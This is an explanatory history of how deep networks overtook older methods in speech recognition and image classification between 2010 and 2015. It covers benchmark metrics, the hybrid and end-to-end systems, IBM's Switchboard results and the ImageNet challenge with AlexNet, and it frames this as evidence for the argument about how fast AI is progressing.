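# Deep learning's advances in speech, translation and image recognition, 2010 to 2015, and the argument from fast progress to urgency

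## Three research fields and how they were tested before 2010

Deep learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns a task from examples by adjusting the numbers in a network of many layers of simple units. The idea is decades old, but for a long time few people used it. Between 2010 and 2015, deep networks became the leading method in speech and image recognition and began to rival older methods in machine translation. Researchers tracked the change with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule, so that anyone can compare systems.

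Some researchers, forecasters and funders argued from the test scores that AI had lately improved surprisingly fast, so advanced AI might come sooner than expected and people should start preparing for it now. We can call this the pace-of-progress argument. Others answered that a program that transcribes phone calls better than last year's program still only transcribes phone calls. The two sides disagree about what people can infer from a series of test results about how near advanced AI is, where "advanced" roughly means able to do most of the work that people do. To judge this, readers need to know what the tests measured and how fast scores were changing before deep learning arrived.

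### What a neural network is

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Numbers go in at one end: the loudness of a sound at various frequencies, say, or the brightness of each dot in a photograph. Each unit in the first layer multiplies its inputs by a set of weights, adds up the products together with a constant, and squeezes the total through a fixed curve. The results become the inputs of the next layer. Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, a joint review by groups at the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM, write the output of a unit as

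y = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = b + w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + …

Here y₁, y₂ and so on are the outputs of the layer below, the w's are the weights and b is the constant. Without the curve, any stack of layers would be equivalent to one weighted sum. Layers between the input and the output are called "hidden", and a network with more than one of them counts as deep. The last layer turns its totals into probabilities, one for each possible answer.

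Training starts with small random weights and a set of labelled examples, which are inputs that people have already paired with the right answer. For each example, the training program computes a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer. The loss is 2.3 if that probability is 0.1, but only 0.36 if it is 0.7. The program then uses backpropagation, which applies the chain rule from the last layer back to the first, to calculate how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. It moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats these steps many times, each time with the next small batch of examples.

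A network with millions of weights can fit almost anything, including accidents of the particular examples in the training set. This is called overfitting, and it ruins performance on new material. Penalising large weights or stopping the training early reduces overfitting, but Hinton and colleagues point out that these remedies work by removing much of the network's modelling power. A very large training set reduces overfitting and keeps that power, but it requires far more computation. Labelled data was also expensive, because a person had to type out each phone call or name the object in each picture. Graphics processors helped with the computation. Chip makers had designed them to draw video games, which requires doing thousands of identical multiplications at once, and training a network consists almost entirely of such multiplications.

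### Word error rate, top-5 error and BLEU

Speech researchers score a transcript by its word error rate. Scoring software lines the transcript up with a correct one and counts the wrong words (substitutions, S), the missing words (deletions, D) and the added words (insertions, I). With N as the number of words that the speaker actually said,

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose someone says "the train to Boston leaves at nine from platform four" and the machine writes "the train to Austin leaves at nine from platform". One of the ten spoken words is wrong and one is missing, so the word error rate is 2/10, or 20 percent. *Babel* (Harper, 2011), an overview of a speech programme at the American intelligence research agency IARPA, gives another example. The speaker says "it is hard to recognize speech" and the machine writes "it's hard to wreck a nice beach". If "it's" is counted as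 "it is", the transcript has two wrong words and two added ones against six spoken, a rate of 67 percent. Because added words count as errors, a very bad transcript can score above 100 percent. Every word also counts equally, so dropping "not" raises the rate no more than dropping "the".

The usual measure in image recognition is top-5 error, which belongs to the ImageNet challenge, a yearly contest from 2010 to 2017 in sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. The system gives five guesses for each photograph:

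top-5 error = photographs whose correct label is not among the five guesses / all photographs

If the label is "leopard" and the system's five guesses are jaguar, cheetah, leopard, lynx and tiger, the answer counts as correct even though the first guess was wrong. The rule allows five guesses because a photograph often shows several things while its label names only one, and it would be unfair to count an error when a system names the table first in a photograph labeled "teapot". Random guessing among 1,000 categories would give a top-5 error of 99.5 percent.

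Translation is harder to score, because a sentence has many good translations. The standard answer is BLEU, which measures how many word sequences in the machine's version also occur in a human reference translation. Let p₁ be the share of the machine's single words that match, p₂ the share of its two-word sequences, and so on up to four words. A sequence can match no more often than it occurs in the reference. Then

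BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

B penalizes translations that are too short. If the machine's translation has length c and the reference has length r, B equals 1 when c ≥ r and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise.

If the reference is "the committee approved the new budget on Monday" and the machine translation is "the committee approved the budget on Monday", all seven of the machine translation's words match, as do five of its six two-word sequences, three of its five three-word sequences and one of its four four-word sequences. The product of these four shares is 1/8, and its fourth root is 0.595. Because the machine translation has seven words and the reference has eight, B is 0.867, and the score is about 0.52. A translator who wrote "on Monday the panel passed the new budget" would score zero because no four-word sequence matches, though the translation is acceptable. In practice, the scoring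 program pools the counts over a whole test set, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

A BLEU score means little by itself. Scores tend to be higher when there are more reference translations to match, and lower when the target language has many word endings to get wrong. The text matters too, since weather bulletins are easier to translate than novels. Two scores are comparable only if they come from the same test set, with the same references, in the same language pair. In January 2017, Sarah Constantin, who blogs as srconstantin, collected the top scores from public translation contests. Arabic into English scored about 0.48 in 2008 and about 0.40 in 2012, while Chinese into English went from 0.30 to 0.32. She concluded that the scores showed no improvement at all, but this follows only if the test texts were the same in both years. If they were not, the lower Arabic score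 may only mean that the later texts were harder. We also can't tell from the 2012 scores for Arabic (0.40) and Korean (0.11) how much better the Arabic systems were.

### The standard methods around 2009

A speech recogniser of 2009 had several parts, which separate groups of specialists had refined for decades. Huang, Baker and Reddy, in *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* (2014), describe the first step: every 10 milliseconds the program took a window of about 25 milliseconds of sound and boiled it down to a short list of numbers, by a recipe that people had designed to keep what distinguishes one speech sound from another. Next came the acoustic model. It treated each speech sound as a series of hidden states, with probabilities for moving from one state to the next (a hidden Markov model). For each state, a Gaussian mixture, which is a weighted sum of bell curves, gave the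 likelihood of the numbers in the current window. A language model supplied the probability of each word given the few words before it, from counts in large bodies of text. The recogniser then searched for the word sequence W that best explained the sound X:

best W = the W that maximises P(X | W) × P(W)

The first factor came from the acoustic model and the second from the language model.

Vision systems also began with a recipe for turning the input into numbers. For each small patch of the picture, the program counted how often brightness changed sharply in each direction, because edges are less affected by lighting than raw brightness is. It joined these counts into one long list for the whole picture. A linear classifier then weighted each count for each category, added up the results and chose the category with the highest total. Almost all the learning from labels happened in that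 last step.

Translation systems learned from texts that already existed in two languages, such as parliamentary records. Software matched the words of paired sentences and extracted a phrase table, a huge list of short word sequences with their possible translations and the probability of each. To translate a new sentence, the program cut it into phrases, looked up their translations, tried different orders, and kept the candidate with the best combined score from the phrase table and a language model of the target language.

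These systems were already statistical, so deep learning did not replace hand-written rules. People still chose which properties of a sound or picture to compute and which parts a system should have. These choices were specific to each field, and a phrase table built for translation was no help in sorting photographs.

### How fast the scores were moving

Speech recognition is by far the best documented of the three fields because the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, ran public tests. For years, the hardest tests used recorded telephone conversations, mainly from a collection named Switchboard. People on the phone mumble, restart and interrupt each other, and in an April 1995 evaluation the best system got 43 percent of the words wrong.

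Five years later NIST (2000) scored the entries of five research sites on about 43,000 words from Switchboard and from CallHome, a second collection of calls. The best single system, from Cambridge University, had an error rate of 25.4 percent. For every hundred words spoken, it got 15.2 wrong, missed 7.7 and added 2.5 that nobody had said. It made at least one mistake in 65 percent of the sentences. The weakest entry had an error rate of 49 percent. In 2002 the best system had an error rate of 23.9 percent on a different set of calls.

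Numbers like these led to the claim that speech recognition had stalled. In May 2010 the writer Robert Fortner published a kind of obituary for the field, and Gizmodo's *Speech Recognition Isn't Dead* quotes his claim that accuracy "flat-lined in 2001". Mark Bahner, commenting at Econlib (2010), objected that the Switchboard curve in Fortner's chart ended in 2002, so its last flat stretch couldn't prove anything.

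Bahner had the stronger case. Chen, Kingsbury and colleagues (2006), in *Advances in Speech Transcription at IBM under the DARPA EARS Program*, report that on the same 2003 test set, the error rate fell from 20.4 percent for that year's most accurate system to 16.1 percent for IBM's 2004 system. IBM achieved this cut of about a fifth in one year with Gaussian mixtures and hidden Markov models. The gain came from better ways of tuning them and from 2,100 hours of training speech, about ten times as much as before. Prasad, Matsoukas and colleagues (2005), in *The 2004 BBN/LIMSI 20xRT English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System*, report an error rate of 13.5 percent on another test set, an improvement of 22.8 percent over their own system of the year before.

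NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* lists tests on telephone speech from 2002 to 2004, but only on meetings from 2005 to 2009. Telephone scores may well have levelled off after 2004, but there were no public tests to show it. This matters for the later argument because a flat line before 2010 may make the drop in error rates after 2010 look like more of a break with the past than it was.

Speech recognition still had a long way to go to match human accuracy. A NIST chart of May 2009, which Harper reprints, shows human transcription error at 2 to 4 percent. Baker, Deng and colleagues (2009) write in *Research Developments and Directions in Speech Recognition and Understanding, Part 1* that systems' accuracy dropped significantly on audio unlike their training data, often even when the difference was slight. They thought the simplest way to improve a system was to train it on more data from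 the task at hand.

There is less evidence for the other two fields. NIST's 2008 list, *Benchmark Tests*, shows machine translation tests running since 2001, but the limits of BLEU make it hard to combine the yearly results into a trend. The ImageNet challenge began in 2010, and earlier image contests used far fewer categories.

Speech researchers were pessimistic about their field. *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* (Moore and Marxer, 2023) compiles surveys, held every six years since 1997, that ask attendees at a leading speech workshop to predict when various developments will happen. The median prediction for when machines would transcribe speech as accurately as the average human transcriber was 2020 in the 1997 survey, 2030 in 2003 and 2035 in 2009, so the expected date receded faster than time passed. The first survey's results were so negative that the people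 involved agreed not to publish them, with the funding agencies in mind. The samples were small (127 people in 2009), and the respondents seem more pessimistic than the 2004 scores would justify. People later found the field's progress surprising partly because experts had come to expect so little.

### Why neural networks were out of favour

Around 1990, some speech recognition researchers trained neural networks with a single hidden layer to replace the Gaussian mixtures, with some success. According to Hinton and colleagues, the computers and training methods of the time could not handle many hidden layers and large amounts of data, and the gain from one hidden layer was too small to challenge the established method. Neural networks remained in use mainly to compute extra inputs for the Gaussian systems.

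Deep networks were also hard to train. Unless researchers chose the starting weights carefully, the corrections that backpropagation sent down through the layers differed greatly in size from layer to layer, and training went badly. In vision, convolutional networks, which apply the same small learned filters at every position in an image, had done very well on handwritten digits. Constantin gives error rates of 0.7 to 0.8 percent for the best of them in 1998. But the digit images were tiny and had only ten possible labels, and it was an open question whether the method would work on ordinary photographs.

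The rival methods were good. Gaussian mixtures were easy to fit, and researchers had spent years tuning them. Their weakness was more theoretical. Hinton and colleagues compare the problem to describing points that lie close to the surface of a sphere. The right kind of model needs only a few numbers to do this, while a mixture of bell curves needs a very large number of curves to cover the surface. They expected speech to be like the sphere, since a fairly small number of moving parts produces it. That was a reason to think something better than Gaussian mixtures was possible, but few people had cause to abandon a working method until a network beat a well-tuned system on a large task. In Moore and Marxer's survey of 2009, 29 percent of respondents said that most speech recognisers would never completely abandon hidden Markov models, and the median guess for when they would was 2033.

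## Speech recognition, 2009 to 2015

Researchers first used deep networks in speech recognition for one part of the recogniser, the acoustic model. They replaced its Gaussian mixtures with a network and kept the hidden Markov model and the language model, a combination called a hybrid system. The small networks of around 1990 were also used in hybrid systems, but had far fewer outputs.

### The hybrid system

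The network classifies short windows of sound, called frames, at a rate of a hundred per second. Its input for each frame includes the neighbouring frames, usually five on each side, and covers about an eighth of a second of speech.

The network's last layer outputs a probability for each state of the hidden Markov model. A state represents part of a phone, which is a single speech sound. People pronounce the same phone differently depending on the sounds before and after it, so the "t" in "tea" differs slightly from the "t" in "tree". Recognisers therefore had a separate model for each phone in each context, and split each model into about three successive states. Many of these combinations are too rare to learn individually, so the training program pools similar ones, which leaves between several hundred and several thousand context-dependent states.

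This is the probability of a state given the sound, P(s | x), while the hidden Markov model needs the likelihood of the sound given the state. Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

P(x | s) = P(s | x) × P(x) / P(s)

P(s) is the prior, the share of all training frames that belong to state s. P(x) is the same for every state, so the program can leave it out without changing which word sequence it chooses. Suppose the network gives a frame a probability of 0.30 for silence and 0.02 for one particular state of "t". If silence makes up 20 percent of the training frames and the "t" state 0.1 percent, dividing by the prior gives 1.5 for silence and 20 for "t". The frame therefore fits "t" far better, although the network gave silence the higher probability. Dahl, Yu and colleagues (2012), in *Context-Dependent Pre-Trained Deep Neural Networks for Large-Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, found this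 division very important when the training recordings contained long silences.

From there the search for the best word sequence runs as it did with Gaussian mixtures.

Training such a network requires a correct state for every frame, and speech has a hundred frames per second, too many for people to label by hand. The labels came from the Gaussian system that the network was replacing. Given a recording and its transcript, that system worked out which state most probably produced each frame. Once the network had learned from these labels, the researchers could use it to relabel the frames more accurately and continue training. Hinton and colleagues note that a better Gaussian system at the start led to a better network at the end.

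### Pre-training and why researchers dropped it

The first successful networks did not start from random weights. In 2006 Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues had published a way to find better starting weights, called pre-training, which handles one layer at a time and needs no labels. The units of the first layer switch on or off in response to a frame of sound. The program then runs the same weights backwards to reconstruct the frame from the pattern of units that are on, and computes how the units respond to the reconstruction. It changes the weight between input v and unit h by

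change in weight = ε × (average of v × h on real sound − average of v × h on reconstructions)

where ε is a small step size. The rule strengthens a connection when its two ends are active together in real speech and weakens it when they are active together in the reconstructions, so the changes die away as the reconstructions come to resemble speech. The first layer's outputs then serve as training data for the second layer, and so on upwards. At the end the researchers add an output layer and train the whole network on labelled frames with ordinary backpropagation.

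Pre-training set off the revival of neural networks in speech, but it accounts for little of the later improvement. Seide, Li and colleagues at Microsoft trained networks with and without it on 309 hours of telephone calls for *Feature Engineering in Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Conversational Speech Transcription*. Leaving out pre-training raised the word error rate by nearly 2 percentage points in networks with two or three hidden layers, but by only 0.3 points in networks with seven. They also tried a simpler substitute, in which they trained a network with one hidden layer briefly on the labels, inserted another layer, trained briefly again, and repeated. With seven layers, this gave an error rate 0.3 points lower than the original method did.

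Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury (2013), in *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition*, conclude that when labelled speech is plentiful, pre-training mainly sets the starting weights to about the right size, and that carefully choosing the range of random starting weights does the same with less computation. Nobody knew this in 2009 because training was too slow to test each part of the training recipe separately. The three researchers describe much of that recipe as intuitive guesswork. Pre-training probably remains more useful for languages with little transcribed speech, because it reduces overfitting.

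### From phones to telephone calls

At a workshop in 2009, Abdel-rahman Mohamed, George Dahl and Hinton, all at the University of Toronto, presented networks with up to eight hidden layers for TIMIT, a small collection of recorded sentences on which systems identify phones (individual speech sounds) rather than words. The networks did only slightly better than the best existing single system, which was Microsoft's. Deng and colleagues recount that Microsoft researchers then compared the two systems' mistakes and found them very different, which persuaded the researchers to look further into deep networks.

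The margins on TIMIT stayed small, and a sceptic in 2010 would have had good reason to wait. Hinton and colleagues list phone error rates on its 192 test sentences: 22.4 percent for a six-layer network with pre-training, 23.4 percent for one without, 21.7 percent for a highly tuned Gaussian system and 20.5 percent for the best network. They also warn that gains on TIMIT often fail to carry over to larger tasks.

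The first larger task was Bing voice search, a Microsoft service that let people look up businesses by speaking into a mobile phone. Dahl, then an intern at Microsoft, worked on it with three of the company's researchers. They had 24 hours of transcribed queries, full of background noise, music, accents and hesitations, and their model had 761 states. Because a typical query had only about two words, they measured the share of queries that the system got entirely right. Their network of five hidden layers got 69.6 percent right, against 63.8 percent for the best Gaussian system they could train on the same recordings, a 16 percent reduction in failed queries.

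The paper also reports tests of individual design choices, using a separate set of queries on which the Gaussian system scored 65.5 percent. A network with one hidden layer scored 59.3 percent when its outputs were the states of plain phones and 68.1 percent when they were the context-dependent states. No other choice made as large a difference. Going from one hidden layer to five added another 2.2 points. So on this task even a shallow network beat the Gaussian mixtures when it used context-dependent states, and it could have done so years earlier if researchers had not assumed that a network couldn't distinguish so many states. But computing power had also been an obstacle. Training the best system took about four days with a graphics processor and, by the paper's estimate, would have taken three months without one.

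Telephone conversation was a much harder test, and a public one. Seide, Li and Yu (2011), in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, scaled the same method up to 309 hours of Switchboard calls and 9,304 states. On one half of a NIST telephone test from 2003, the word error rate fell from 27.4 percent with Gaussian mixtures to 18.5 percent with a deep network, a cut of a third. On the Switchboard half of NIST's test from 2000 it fell from 23.6 to 16.1 percent. The follow-up paper by Seide and colleagues breaks the second result down into steps:

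| System | Word error rate, Switchboard half of the 2000 test |
|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures | 23.6% |
| Network with one hidden layer, one frame as input | 26.0% |
| Ten neighbouring frames added to the input | 22.4% |
| Same number of weights, spread over seven hidden layers | 17.1% |
| Training frames relabelled with the network | 16.4% |
| Smallest weights set to zero | 16.1% |

Depth helped the most here. Widening the single layer to 16,000 units only brought the error rate to 22.1 percent. The table doesn't show how much the context-dependent states contributed, because every network in it used them. But Yu, Seide and Li (2012), in a summary also titled *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, name these states, the neighbouring frames and the depth as the three sources of the gain. Depth may have helped more than it had on Bing because there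 was about thirteen times as much speech to learn from.

The cut of a third is measured against a Gaussian system with an error rate of 27.4 percent, which went through each recording once, made no adjustment for individual speakers and learned from the same 309 hours of speech. That makes it the right baseline for judging the network, but Gaussian mixtures could do better. Microsoft's best Gaussian system, with 2,000 hours of speech, several passes and speaker adjustment, had an error rate of 18.6 percent on the same calls. The 2011 network reached about the same accuracy with a much simpler system and a fraction of the data. The large drop in the record error rate came over the next four years.

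The gain carried over to other kinds of speech. Without new training, the network cut errors by 26 percent on voicemail and by 28 percent on teleconferences. The error rates were still 22.9 and 24.4 percent, well above those on calls that resembled the training data.

People with longer vocal tracts have lower resonances, and engineers had long corrected for this by stretching or squeezing the frequency scale for each speaker. On the 2000 test, this correction reduced the Gaussian system's errors by 9 percent but, to the researchers' surprise, reduced those of the seven-layer network by only 2 percent. The network had already learned most of the correction from examples. This was early evidence that deep networks could replace hand-built expertise, although it concerned only one kind of expertise in one field.

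### The paper by four research groups

In 2012 the groups at Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM published a joint review with results on five tasks. The figures are word error rates, except for Bing, where they are the share of queries with any mistake.

| Task | Hours of training speech | Deep network | Gaussian mixtures, same data | Gaussian mixtures, more data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone calls, 2003 test | 309 | 18.5% | 27.4% | 18.6% (2,000 hours) |
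| Telephone calls, 2000 test | 309 | 16.1% | 23.6% | 17.1% (2,000 hours) |
| English broadcast news | 50 | 17.5% | 18.8% | – |
| Bing voice search | 24 | 30.4% | 36.2% | – |
| Google Voice Input | 5,870 | 12.3% | – | 16.0% (far more than 5,870 hours) |
| YouTube videos | 1,400 | 47.6% | 52.3% | – |

The network made fewer errors than the Gaussian system in every comparison, but the margins varied widely. It cut errors by about a third on telephone calls, by 9 percent on YouTube and by 7 percent on broadcast news, where IBM had put a great deal of work into the Gaussian system. Quoting only the telephone result therefore overstates the typical gain. The network still got nearly half the words wrong on YouTube, so speech recognition was not solved.

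The agreement between the groups mattered because one laboratory can easily make a new method look good by comparing it with a badly tuned old one. Three competing companies had each spent years on their own Gaussian systems, and each found that the network beat its best one with the same amount of data or less. The recordings ranged from news readers to people speaking search queries into phones. Switchboard was also a public benchmark, so other groups could check the result.

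The four institutions' results were not fully independent. Google based its network loosely on one of the Toronto designs, and IBM's pre-training resembled Microsoft's recipe. The review therefore shows that one recipe worked in several places. This is weaker evidence than four separate discoveries would be, but it is what an engineer deciding whether to switch would want to know. Hinton and colleagues expected the performance gap between networks and Gaussian mixtures to keep growing for some time. They thought the main drawback of networks was that their training was hard to spread over many computers.

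### The Tianjin demonstration

Rick Rashid, Microsoft's chief research officer, demonstrated the new recogniser publicly during a talk in Tianjin, China, on 25 October 2012, according to International Business Times' *Microsoft Unveils Incredible Real-Time Speech And Language Translation Technology In China*. Rashid spoke English to an audience of Chinese students, and seconds after each sentence a computer repeated it in Mandarin in an imitation of his voice. Two weeks later, Microsoft released the video along with Rashid's post on the history of the technology, *Microsoft Research shows a promising new breakthrough in speech translation technology*.

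In the demonstration, a recogniser turned Rashid's English into text, a translation program turned the text into Chinese, and a synthesiser spoke the Chinese. Only the recogniser used the new deep networks. For the translation, Microsoft customised its existing Translator service, which was still a statistical system, to the content of Rashid's speech. The synthesiser was new software that could reproduce a person's voice in a language they did not speak.

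Rashid was fairly careful in his claims. GeekWire quotes him as calling the translation "far from perfect" and saying that speech recognition had seen "the most dramatic change in accuracy" since the late 1970s. *Speech-to-speech translation*, a post on the linguists' blog Language Log, called the demonstration "less of a breakthrough than an evolutionary step" because it combined new versions of three technologies that had all been improving gradually. That seems right about the demonstration as a whole, but a bit ungenerous to the speech recogniser. Better input had made an older translation system look better, on a talk whose subject the system's engineers knew beforehand. The danger for the argument about fast progress was that a viewer would wrongly conclude that machines had suddenly learned to translate.

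### Deep Speech

A hybrid system still needed a Gaussian system to label its frames, a dictionary that listed the phones in each word, and a hidden Markov model. *Deep Speech* (Hannun, Case and colleagues, 2014), from the Chinese company Baidu, did without all three. Its network takes a spectrogram, a record of the loudness at each frequency over time, and gives probabilities at each moment for the letters of the alphabet, a space, an apostrophe and a "blank". One of its five hidden layers is recurrent, meaning that it passes information from moment to moment, both forward and backward through the sentence. Researchers call such a system end-to-end because a single network converts sound to letters.

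The difficulty is that a transcript does not show when each letter was spoken. Alex Graves and colleagues had solved this in 2006 with a method called connectionist temporal classification. To turn the moment-by-moment outputs into text, the method merges repeated letters and then deletes the blanks, so "c c blank a t t" becomes "cat", and so does "c blank a a blank t". A blank between two l's keeps them apart in a word like "hello". The probability of a text is then

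P(text | sound) = the sum, over all output sequences that reduce to the text, of the product of their moment-by-moment probabilities

Training raises this probability for the correct transcript, so the network finds the timing on its own.

Left to itself, the network spelled by ear. It wrote "bostin" for "boston", and "arther n tickets for the game" for "are there any tickets for the game". The Baidu team therefore kept a separate language model, built in the old way from counts of word sequences. In the version for their tests on noisy speech, the text for it came to 220 million phrases. The system chose the text with the highest value of

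log P(text | sound) + α × log P(text in the language model) + β × number of words

with α and β tuned on separate recordings. So "end-to-end" was true only up to a point.

Deep Speech's accuracy depended heavily on the amount of training data. Hannun and colleagues tested it on the whole of NIST's 2000 telephone test, including the harder CallHome conversations. With 300 hours of training speech, its error rate was 25.9 percent, no better than a Gaussian system's 25.8 percent and much worse than a hybrid system's 18.4 percent. When the team used 2,300 hours and averaged the outputs of four networks, the error rate fell to 16.0 percent, the best published result on the full test. Removing the hand-built parts made the system simpler but did not by itself make it more accurate, though it could catch up once it had over seven times as much speech. The comparison with the hybrid system also somewhat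 favors Deep Speech's design, because the hybrid was trained only on the smaller collection of calls.

Baidu's results on noisy speech support the same conclusion. The team mixed thousands of hours of clean recordings with clips of background noise, and played loud noise through headphones to some speakers as they read, because people speak differently in loud surroundings. In one comparison on 100 noisy recordings, a network trained on clean speech got 28.7 percent of words wrong, and one also trained on speech with added noise got 22.6 percent wrong. The two were about equal on clean speech. In a test against four commercial systems, Baidu's full system had an error rate of 19.1 percent on noisy speech, compared with 30.5 percent for Google's, the best competitor. But Baidu built this test itself, with ten speakers, and scored only the 82 noisy recordings for which every system returned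 an answer. On clean speech, its lead over Google was less than a tenth of a percentage point. A year later, in *Deep Speech 2* (2015), Baidu claimed to have significantly narrowed the gap with human transcribers.

### IBM's 8.0 percent

The lowest error rates on Switchboard still came from complicated hybrid systems. In *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System*, Saon, Kuo and colleagues (2015) reported error rates of 8.0 percent on the Switchboard half of the 2000 test and 14.1 percent on the CallHome half. For the Switchboard half, they listed 12.6 percent for Deep Speech and 10.4 percent for IBM's previous best.

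Their paper breaks down the improvement. IBM's earlier networks had learned from 262 hours of calls, and the best single one had an error rate of 11.8 percent. With 1,975 hours and a larger set of states, a plain deep network, a convolutional network and a recurrent network each had error rates between 9.9 and 10.4 percent. The networks made different mistakes, so merging the recurrent and convolutional ones into one model lowered the rate to 9.3 percent.

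Nearly all the remaining improvement came from the language model, which contains no information about sound. A bigger table of word-sequence counts, built from more text, lowered the error rate to 8.8 percent, though 0.1 to 0.2 points of this came from a more thorough search. A more elaborate statistical model that groups words into classes lowered it to 8.4 percent, and neural language models lowered it to 8.0 percent. Saon and colleagues rank the language models as their most important improvement. They also say that a strong Gaussian system helped. It still supplied the frame labels six years after the Toronto group presented its phone-recognition networks.

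Speech recognition therefore improved in several steps up to 2015, rather than suddenly through one invention. The deep acoustic model gave a large gain in 2011 and made good results much easier to get. Saon and colleagues remark that many groups could now reach 12 to 14 percent with fairly simple systems. To get to 8.0 percent, IBM used about seven and a half times as much transcribed speech as for its earlier networks, several networks at once, a lot of text, and a team that had worked on the problem for decades. Still, the total change was large. On the same calls, Cambridge University's winning system of 2000 had an error rate of 19.3 percent, and IBM's winning Gaussian system of 2004 had one of 15.2 percent in that year's evaluation.

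Saon and colleagues put human error on this test at around 4 percent. Extrapolating from past trends, they predicted that machines would match it within ten years, most likely with several orders of magnitude more training data. IBM's next system cut the error rate to 6.6 percent within a year (Saon, Sercu and colleagues, 2016, *The IBM 2016 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System*).

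## Image recognition, 2010 to 2015

A single contest entry changed image recognition more than any single system had changed speech recognition. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto entered a deep network in the ImageNet challenge. Its top-5 error was 16.4 percent, compared with 26.2 percent for the best rival. The following year, most entrants used deep networks. How well this result measures progress depends partly on how the organisers built the test.

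### How the organisers built the challenge

Earlier image contests were small. The best known, PASCAL VOC, had 20 categories and, in 2010, fewer than 20,000 pictures. In 2009, researchers began publishing ImageNet, a far larger collection meant to cover most English nouns. Its categories come from WordNet, a database that groups synonyms and arranges the groups from general to specific. By August 2014, ImageNet had 14.2 million pictures in 21,841 categories, of which the yearly challenge used 1,000. The organisers describe the challenge in Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*.

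ImageNet's creators found its pictures by typing category names into image search engines. Each engine returned at most about a thousand pictures per search, so they also searched for variants, such as "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound" for "whippet", and repeated the searches in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian.

Search engines return many wrong pictures, so the organisers paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check them. Workers read the definition of a category, then marked which pictures in a batch contained the object. Several workers judged each picture. The number depended on the category, since nearly anyone can recognise a cat but it might take five people to agree on a Burmese cat. To set the number, the organisers had at least ten workers vote on a sample of pictures from each category and worked out how reliable each pattern of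 votes was. They later rechecked 1,500 test pictures and found five wrong labels, so the labelled object is almost always somewhere in the picture.

No category in the challenge contains another, so the list cannot include both "dog" and "poodle". In 2011 the organisers replaced 321 categories, including some, such as "New Zealand beach", that have no clear outline for a program to locate. In 2012 they replaced another 90 with breeds of dog, bringing the total to 120 breeds. Over a tenth of the categories now required distinctions that many people can't make. The categories and pictures then stayed the same, so scores from 2012 onwards are directly comparable, while comparisons with 2010 and 2011 are a bit less exact.

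Entrants received about 1.28 million labelled pictures for training and another 50,000 for checking their work. They also received 100,000 test pictures without labels, so nobody could fit a system to the answers. They sent their guesses to the organisers' server, which calculated the error. The test set was large enough that luck had little effect on the results. Russakovsky and colleagues give a 99.9 percent confidence interval of 16.0 to 16.8 percent for the winning error of 2012.

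### Image recognition before the 2012 contest

A team led by NEC's American laboratory won the first ImageNet challenge in 2010 with an error rate of 28.2 percent, and Xerox's European research centre won in 2011 with 25.8 percent. Both used the standard approach of the time, hand-designed features with linear classifiers.

Neural networks were already winning smaller contests. A group at the Swiss institute IDSIA won a traffic-sign contest in 2011 with convolutional networks. In February 2012, Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber reported in *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* that their networks made half as many errors as humans on traffic signs and were nearly as accurate as humans on handwritten digits. Doubts remained about whether such networks would work on ordinary photographs, since governments design traffic signs to be easy to tell apart.

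A Google network attracted more public attention in 2012. Quoc Le and colleagues trained it on unlabelled still frames from YouTube videos and found that one of its units responded to cat faces. After further training on labelled ImageNet pictures, it chose the right category, out of about 20,000, for 15.8 percent of pictures. This was a large improvement on the previous best result.

### The network that won in 2012

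The winning network has 60 million weights, and Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe its design. People usually call it AlexNet, after Alex Krizhevsky. Its input is a picture 224 dots wide and 224 dots high, with three colour values for each dot, which makes 150,528 numbers. These pass through eight layers of weights:

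| Layer | Size | Input to each filter or unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 filters | 11 × 11 dots in three colours |
| 2 | 256 filters | 5 × 5 positions in 48 of the maps from layer 1 |
| 3 | 384 filters | 3 × 3 positions in all 256 maps from layer 2 |
| 4 | 384 filters | 3 × 3 positions in 192 of the maps from layer 3 |
| 5 | 256 filters | 3 × 3 positions in 192 of the maps from layer 4 |
| 6 and 7 | 4,096 units each | Everything from the layer below |
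| 8 | 1,000 outputs, one per category | Everything from layer 7 |

A filter is a small grid of weights. The program places it over one part of the picture, multiplies each weight by the value underneath, adds up the products and moves on to the next position. The results form a map of where the filter's pattern occurs. A first-layer filter uses the same 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 weights at every position, while a unit connected to the whole picture would need 150,528. Reusing the weights also means that a filter that has learned to detect a slanted edge can find one anywhere in the picture.

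A step called pooling follows layers 1, 2 and 5. It keeps only the largest value in each 3 × 3 neighbourhood of a map, which shrinks the maps and makes the exact position of a pattern matter less.

After training, many first-layer filters responded to edges at particular angles and others to blobs of colour, though nobody had designed them to. Engineers had been building edge detectors by hand for years, so training had replaced part of their work, as it had in speech.

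Most of the network's 60 million weights are in layer 6. Krizhevsky and colleagues report that no convolutional layer contains more than 1 percent of them, but that removing any of the middle ones increased the error rate of the network's first guess by about 2 percentage points. The number of layers therefore mattered for reasons beyond the weights they added.

The units compute

f(x) = max(0, x)

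where x is the weighted sum of the unit's inputs. The unit outputs x when it is positive and zero otherwise, and researchers call it a rectified linear unit. The older curve, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), flattens out at both ends. At x = 5 its slope is only 0.007, and backpropagation multiplies each correction by the slope, so a unit with a large input hardly learns. The slope of a rectified unit is 1 for every positive x. In a test on a collection of small pictures, a four-layer network with rectified units reached a given training error six times faster than one with another flattening curve, tanh. The Toronto group write that they could not have experimented with such large networks without this change.

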